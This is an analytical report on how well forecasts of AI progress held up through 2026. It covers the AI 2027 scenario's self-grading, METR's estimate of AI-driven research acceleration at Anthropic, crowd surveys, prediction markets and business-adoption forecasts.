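In August 2025, some commentators took GPT-5 as evidence of a wider slowdown in AI. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) described a "downshift" from giant leaps to incremental gains as a defining feature of the industry. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that the slowdown story was wrong and that people's expectations had shaped it.

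The pessimists were right that the training compute of the best models had grown slowly. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. It was reasonable to doubt that ever-larger pretraining runs alone would keep producing progress.

Those who inferred that progress had slowed were wrong. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. Both dates fall in the period when people were waiting for GPT-5. In its summer progress report, METR (2025) said autonomous capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term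 trend.

In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR called an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, reached nearly five hours. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 41.3% by November 2026, partly because testers gave the agents more money and help.

Even someone who ignored the disappointment over GPT-5 and extrapolated the trend would have underestimated later progress. If the pace from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had continued for another six months, the time horizon would have reached about four and a half hours in February 2026. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon that month at about fourteen and a half hours. The estimate used a newer version of METR's method and had a very wide margin of error, but its lower bound was still about six hours.

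## The AI 2027 scenario measured against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, April 2025) predicted that AI progress would speed up sharply because AI would take over more and more of AI research. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. In 2027, which the authors call the takeoff, OpenBrain automates all its programming and then builds superintelligence.

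Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. For AI 2027, the group ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. The group said its goal was predictive accuracy, and it included many numbers that anyone could check later. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which they slow down.

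### The most likely year and the median

The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' most likely one, not their median, as they explained in a note they added to the scenario's front page in November 2025. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

The most likely year and the median differ because these forecasts are skewed. A future AI system can't arrive before today, but it could take decades, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then declines slowly. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance of this by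 June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

Lifland therefore gave a 40% probability to the 31 months before his median, or about 15% a year, and another 40% to the four decades after it, or about 1% a year. His most likely year almost certainly comes before his median.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Some readers understandably missed this, because the group had put the year in the title and described the takeoff month by month.

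### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events, using what it called a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a level that the world has already reached, a simple version is:

pace = time the scenario took to reach the level ÷ time the world took

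In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication. Simply dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of about a third of the scenario's. The delay ratio is the inverse of the pace, or about 3.

Across all the numerical predictions, the group put the pace at about 65%. Dividing the scenario's dates by that figure gives a rough new schedule. From April 2025, the takeoff was 21 months away and superintelligence 32 months away. At 65% of the pace, those waits become about 32 and 49 months:

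| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

In July 2026 the group added that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the August change may have come from leaving out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the scenario's worst misses.

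The result also depends on the method of averaging. The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first, so that a topic with many predictions doesn't dominate. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters prefer the lower number, which is to their credit, since they were grading their own predictions.

A bigger problem is that the new schedule assumes a constant pace. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But if AI speeds up AI research, as the scenario centrally claims, a pace measured in 2025 could be much too slow for 2027.

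### Revenue ahead, benchmarks behind

The individual results varied a lot:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the curve | 0.66 or 1.04 of the predicted pace |
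| AI's speed-up of software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind |

The clearest miss was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. At the end of the year, the best score was still about four points below the mid-year forecast. Respondents to the AI Digest survey about 2025 were also too optimistic about this benchmark.

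AI 2027's April 2025 graph of METR's time horizon contained an error and rose faster than the scenario's model did. The 80% horizon rose at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph and 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model. The 0.66 figure is the right grade for the forecast, because readers saw the faulty graph, but the 1.04 figure is better evidence about whether the model's assumptions were sensible.

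The poor grade for research speed-up also comes partly from a starting estimate that was too high. The authors made their estimate for early 2025 before METR's first developer trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project said that its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The speed-up did grow over the year, but from a much lower level than the authors had assumed.

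Training runs may also have fallen behind the scenario. Its chapter on late 2025 describes a model called Agent-1 that takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. In February 2026, the group's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Companies keep these numbers secret, though, and the group said it was very unsure.

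AI 2027 did better in its qualitative predictions. It correctly predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would be unreliable and that few people would use them. In August 2026 the authors judged their early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and their mid-2026 chapter less so. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. They had also expected the public to pay more attention to AI than their chosen survey showed.

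### Dates that moved later, then earlier

During 2025 the authors came to think that they had been too aggressive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new forecasting model that the group released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario. A large part of the difference was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026 the dates moved back again:

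| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how quickly time horizons were doubling from every 5.5 months to every four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast both as a data point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement.

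In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which it calls uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date is November 2027. Nobody has measured the doubling time well enough to choose between the two dates.

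The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", a harder milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

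Their separate methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods use data about a single company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason for the November change was a study by METR. For about eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined data on Anthropic's research, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as finding that the company had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

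The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the score had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. The rate increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of estimating test difficulty give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

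METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Some researchers told METR that they now tried ideas they would once have skipped, because an agent could write the code for an experiment that used to take a day or two to set up.

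Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can see the rise in the index but not the evidence against training compute as its cause, and they can see only part of the case for the 80% guess.

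### Five months ahead of the scenario

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two numbers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). When they reproduced the scenario's path with their model, it reached that speed around April 2027. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

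In February, research speed-up was one of the measures on which the scenario looked most clearly too fast. Nine months later, the scenario looked too slow on a closely related measure. Both measure how much AI is helping to build AI, but the earlier one covered only software research, while the later one covers progress as a whole. The February grade was reasonable on the evidence then available, but it was a poor guide to what would happen next because the speed-up was accelerating, and a forecast of rapid growth tends to look exaggerated early in an acceleration.

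The AI 2027 team's later, more cautious forecast was less accurate than the scenario. In August, the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR's numbers are right, that forecast has a Brier score of more than 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. Other well-informed people were also too cautious. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

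Some support comes from Anthropic itself. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

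### How much the estimate can support

The index may not represent AI research as a whole. It consists mostly of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. The estimated speed-up also depends on where the trend is assumed to break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's index, found a speed-up of 1.86 times if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it came at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series.

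There is also a question about whether researchers can really be working as fast as the numbers imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, the other being training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

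algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With computing power fixed, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the requirement to perhaps ten times, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, sees that match as a reason to take the estimate seriously.

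In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli says he thinks gains of this size are implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. The OpenAI answers seem more trustworthy than the polls, since people find it easier to picture losing colleagues than to estimate how much AI multiplies their productivity, but the answers come from a different company.

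Tadepalli's stronger objection concerns computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause of the acceleration, though it did rule out training compute. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy them more computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. At exactly half, AI alone would be speeding up progress by about 1.45 times instead of 1.7, and the scenario's five-month deficit would shrink or disappear. AI arguably deserves credit for the extra experiments too, because it made them worth running, but Anthropic still has to pay for the computers, so that part of the speed-up can't grow as easily as AI's own contribution.

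Tadepalli also observes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models during 2026, although its figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI were already determining which company leads, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Even if METR's estimate were fully confirmed, it would apply only to AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence much later think that AI will struggle in fields where data are scarce and results are hard to grade, and the study did not test that.

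The doubling on gradable benchmarks is therefore fairly well supported, while the 80% share is an informed guess. The authors' claim to be five months behind events depends on both. It is good evidence that they were too cautious at the end of 2025, but it doesn't establish that the takeoff will begin on the scenario's schedule. METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

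The scenario's predictions for 2027 are open, and they may be hard to grade even after the year ends. Since August 2026, the authors have said that their forecasts assume developers go as fast as the technology allows, and the November forecast excludes any substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic has already postponed its next pretraining run, partly for safety reasons. The authors have not said how long a delay would have to be to count as substantial. Unless they do, a missed date in 2027 could mean either that the forecast was too aggressive or that its condition was never met.

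## Survey and prediction-market questions that resolved below the crowd's forecast

*AI 2027* comes from a small group of people who share many views. A crowd forecast combines answers from dozens or thousands of people, which cancels out some individual mistakes but not the ones most of them share. Between 2023 and 2026, crowds overestimated AI on some questions and underestimated it on others.

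### How many answers become one number

A forecasting survey collects each person's answer once, and the organisers usually report the median. If five people forecast a company's revenue at $10, $14, $16, $30 and $500 billion, the median is $16 billion and the mean is $114 billion, so one extreme answer affects the median much less than the mean. But respondents have little reason to work hard on their answers, because the most they can win is usually a good place in a ranking.

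People can revise their answers on a forecasting platform until the question closes. Metaculus has described its main number as a time-weighted median of its users' forecasts, and has described a second version that gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from the middle. For questions about quantities, users give a range of possible values. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), the combined median was about 24%, with half the probability between 22% and 27%.

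Platforms generally use scoring rules that reward honesty, such as the Brier score. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is:

expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 60% has an expected score of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%.

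A prize for coming first encourages forecasters to take risks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a strategy that does brilliantly half the time and fails completely the other half is much more likely to top a ranking than a calibrated one. The paper is about AI forecasters, but the same is true of people.

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance and can buy at 0.40 expects to gain 0.20 a share, and their buying pushes the price up. The price at which buying and selling balance serves as the crowd's probability. Manifold uses play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money.

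People can make money in prediction markets by knowing things others don't, including company secrets. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

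AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about what would happen by the end of 2025. The organisers recruited the 421 respondents mostly through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views made the group more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

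| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
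| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |

RE-Bench scores the AI's starting code as 0 and an expert's reference solution as 1. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the maximum possible according to Epoch AI's calculations. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, so the best model available may have done better.

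The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. Most respondents wrongly expected no rise for chemical and biological risk. After OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they expected to leave that question unresolved, but the final grading counted it as a yes.

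### Why respondents overshot

Respondents who forecast very high scores on SWE-bench Verified reasoned that the new reasoning models suited programming problems, that developers would train their models to do well on such a popular benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with these reasons and finds it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped at 80.9%. It estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, which is too few to explain the gap, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model at some point.

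A misleading starting point may partly explain the high forecasts. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned from about that figure. Binksmith and colleagues say that o3 had five attempts at each problem, whereas the survey counted only single-attempt scores. The best single-attempt score that December was 62%. Adding 16 points to o3's score would have produced a forecast of 88%, while adding them to the single-attempt score would have produced 78%. The 88% forecast would have been too high even though the actual gain from 62% was slightly more than 16 points.

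Most respondents were also less sure than the median of 88% suggests. Some gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 87% of those ranges did. The best score passed 88% soon after the deadline. The benchmark tracker *Progress across reasoning, coding, science, and job displacement* lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. Counting from the start of 2025, that gives a delay ratio of about 1.3. But by then OpenAI had warned that test material was leaking into training data, so the later scores are less trustworthy.

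The forecast about public concern was much further off in relative terms. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Respondents expected the share naming computers or technology to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about a ninth as much. Those who gave the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number. The absolute error was small, equivalent to six people naming the issue instead of 20 in a poll of 1,000.

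### Two groups behind one accurate median

The combined forecast for FrontierMath came within a point of the outcome, largely because of how many people happened to answer before and after the o3 announcement. The median among those who answered before it was about 30 points too low, and o3 passed that figure within weeks. The median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

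The later group had overreacted to one impressive result. Epoch AI's reviewer made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. These forecasts were too high partly because OpenAI had reported a score of about 24% from its own tests of o3, while the question was resolved using Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

The forecasts that were too low also relied on poor starting values. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Their revenue figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old number accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest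 came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the most aggressive forecasters did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organization's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their worst results were overpredictions, on SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two, but they beat most participants on Cybench and on public concern.

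### Market questions that resolved below the price

Release dates for GPT-5 were the best-known case of traders expecting something too soon. Several other markets also ended below the crowd's number, and in most of them the models' abilities were not the main reason:

| Question | Crowd's number | Outcome | Main cause | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will someone claim the ARC-AGI grand prize by the end of 2025? | 49% (December 2024) | Unclaimed | Prize rules | 0.24 |
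| Will the prize-winning score on ARC-AGI-2 be at least 50% in 2025? | 19% (November 2025) | 24% | Prize rules and capability | 0.04 |
| Will OpenAI release an open model before June 2025? | 59% (April 2025) | Released 5 August | Company's choice | 0.35 |
| The same, before July 2025 | 62% (April 2025) | Released 5 August | Company's choice | 0.38 |
| The same, before August 2025 | 79% (April 2025) | Released 5 August | Company's choice | 0.62 |

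Only the three forecasts about OpenAI's open model had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%.

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* required a score of at least 85% on puzzles that the organisers keep private. The market price stood at 49% days before OpenAI's o3 scored roughly 75% to 88%, depending on how much computing it used. o3 did not win the prize because ARC Prize, which runs the contest, excludes closed models and requires winners to publish their methods.

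In March 2025 the organisers moved the contest to a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, with a computing limit of about $0.42 per puzzle, according to Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* The original Manifold market had fallen to 20% by June. ARC Prize reported that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and the best scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

In the comments on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, traders concluded that a closed model would not count. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* shows related markets from November 2025, in which traders gave a 19% chance of a prize-winning score of 50% but an 85% chance that some language model would report more than 50% on ARC. The titles don't make clear whether both markets concern the same version of the test, so the exclusion of closed models may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 19% would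 have been misleading as a forecast of what AI could do.

The outcome does show some limit on capability, since cheap, open systems could not yet solve most of the harder puzzles. Nobody had claimed the grand prize by June 2026, when traders in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* gave a 45% chance that someone would by the end of the year. That question is still open.

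Traders on Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* were forecasting a business decision, and capability had almost nothing to do with their miss. The rules only required OpenAI to publish the weights of a reasoning model or of any language model at least as advanced as GPT-3. OpenAI had owned such models for years and could have published one at any time. The traders' median date was in late May. Manifold's *Next model open sourced by OpenAI?* resolved on 5 August, so the delay ratio was between 2 and 3, although the forecast for August missed by only five days.

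The same prices show that small markets can be unreliable. Traders gave an 87% chance of a release before September but only 84% before November. Those odds can't both be right, because a release before September is also a release before November. Only about 36 people had traded, and small errors like this can last when nobody stands to gain much by correcting them.

Even a well-worded question can depend on somebody's judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi staff member decides whether an event meets the stated conditions. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* stood at 60% in April 2025. If no clear test appeared, its creator could resolve it to their own estimate of the probability, so traders were partly forecasting one person's opinion.

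Traders in release markets have also been too cautious. On 9 May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date* market gave a 23% chance of a release before July. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. That launch should count, because the rules allow for other names for the model people expected to be called Claude 5. By the launch, many of the market's earlier deadlines had resolved "no".

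### The State of AI Report's own predictions

The State of AI Report's predictions come from one publication rather than a crowd, but they form a complete series. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the ten that it made in 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Two of the misses were plainly too aggressive:

- A major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and spending on advertising aimed at or run by agents would reach $5 billion. The report found no evidence of either.
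- A video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch. The top five were all conventional games, led by League of Legends.

The third missed prediction was that countries without advanced AI of their own would adopt "AI neutrality" as a foreign-policy doctrine. This prediction overestimated diplomatic change, and its failure provides little evidence about the pace of the technology.

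In 2024 the report predicted a breakout success for a game built around generative AI, and in 2025 it marked that prediction a miss. It then predicted a much harder achievement in games for the following year.

By the report's own grading, nine of its 30 predictions from 2023 to 2025 were misses. Eight were too optimistic, and one was too cautious. That one predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The imbalance is weaker evidence of over-optimism than it looks, because a wrong prediction that something will happen, made without a probability, is usually wrong because the thing didn't happen. There could have been many overly cautious misses only if the report had predicted more slumps and failures.

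Some of the grades are also debatable. The report gave partial credit to its prediction that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish, because people disagreed about how much the year's discoveries mattered. But it gave full credit to its prediction that Chinese AI would overtake the American frontier, because a Chinese model led a single web-development ranking.

### Whether crowds lean towards overprediction

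These results do not show a general tendency to overpredict. In the AI Digest survey, five of the seven quantities ended above the median forecast, two of them only just. The survey doesn't prove a tendency to underpredict either, because five or more of seven independent outcomes would land above the forecast 23% of the time if each were equally likely to land above or below it.

They were not independent. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together, and probably helped companies sell more. The forecasts moved together too, as Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to most others. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information on the crowd's lean as this many independent questions:

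effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nobody has measured the correlation between the seven questions, but if it were 0.5, they would count as only 1.75 independent questions. Even seven misses in the same direction would then have been little better evidence than two independent ones. The four underpredictions in the 2022 tournament are weak evidence for the same reason.

Adding more questions from the same year would help only a little, and the choice of questions is also biased. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that platforms tend to carry questions that competitive forecasters find interesting. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of individual forecasts, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated progress in capabilities. It cautions that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

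Older evidence suggests that the direction of the error depends on the subject. In a 2023 study of AI questions on Metaculus, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters' tendency to guess too high or too low differed significantly between questions about benchmarks and questions about computing power and research publications. The forecasts were better than chance, but their average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, so AI was an unusually hard subject to forecast.

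The AI Digest survey fits that pattern, with forecasts for the same year that were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. A better test would repeat the same questions over several years in which AI advanced for different reasons. In January 2026, AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which again asked for forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, this time for the end of December 2026. By the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters had already raised its expectations of AI's impact.

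## Forecasts of business adoption and economic effect

Many AI forecasts concern how many businesses will use AI, what it will replace and how much it will add to the economy. These are usually harder to grade than forecasts about benchmarks, because "using AI" can mean anything from one employee's experiment to a system the whole company depends on.

### Gartner's forecast for web search

On 19 February 2024, the business research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) forecast that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024) reported a poll in which four in five search specialists expected search volume to change by then.

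"By 2026" could mean by the start or the end of the year. If it means the start, the forecast missed. Traditional search made up about 10% of American desktop computer use in the last quarter of 2025, the same as a year earlier, according to Tubefilter's *AI isn’t just changing where we search. It’s changing how we search* (2026). The delay ratio is at least 1.5 and rising. If it means the end, the forecast has 25 days left and is very likely to miss. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Its search revenue was 12% higher than a year before, and clicks on its advertisements were up 8% (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

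Alphabet's figures don't fully settle whether Gartner's prediction was right, because Google search now includes AI Mode, which answers questions much as a chatbot does. Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) describes AI Mode's usage as growing faster than its revenue. If "traditional" search excludes AI Mode, some of Google's growth is the change Gartner predicted, although those users stayed with Google.

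There is also evidence of a real decline in US desktop search. MarTech's *Google searches per U.S. user down nearly 20%* reports that the average American desktop user made almost a fifth fewer Google searches than a year earlier, probably because AI answers saved them from searching again. The number of desktop users would have had to rise by about 25% (1 ÷ 0.8) to make up for that, which is hard to believe. But this covers only one country and one kind of device. According to PPC Land, a broader check by the marketing agency Fractl covered just over a million popular search terms. About 29% of the search volume was declining and nearly as much was growing, and SEO-Day's *1M keywords* (2026) describes the total as largely stable.

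Gartner was right that chatbots would answer questions people used to type into a search engine, but it seems to have assumed that the number of questions would stay about the same. In its later survey of 377 American consumers, only about a third thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new, and Gartner (2026) concluded that chatbots were far from replacing the older channels.

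### Salesforce's billion agents

Marc Benioff set a target of one billion Agentforce agents by 31 December 2025. Salesforce has tended to publicise customers and revenue instead of a count of agents, but those figures are enough to assess the target. According to CIO Dive, Agentforce had 4,000 paying customer companies in the spring of 2025, up from 3,000 a quarter earlier. Even if that number had grown tenfold by the deadline, each customer would have needed 25,000 agents on average to reach one billion.

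Revenue figures also show how far Agentforce was from the target of a billion agents. In February 2026, it was bringing in $800 million a year, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Spread over a billion agents, that would be 80 cents per agent per year. Salesforce Ben, a site for people who work with the software, later reported that the figure had reached $1 billion. Agentforce is still a successful product by ordinary standards.

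### How many firms use AI

In October 2023, Gartner (2023) forecast that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models, or deployed applications built on them, by 2026, up from under 5% at the time. Whether the forecast came true depends on which businesses count as enterprises and how much use counts as adoption.

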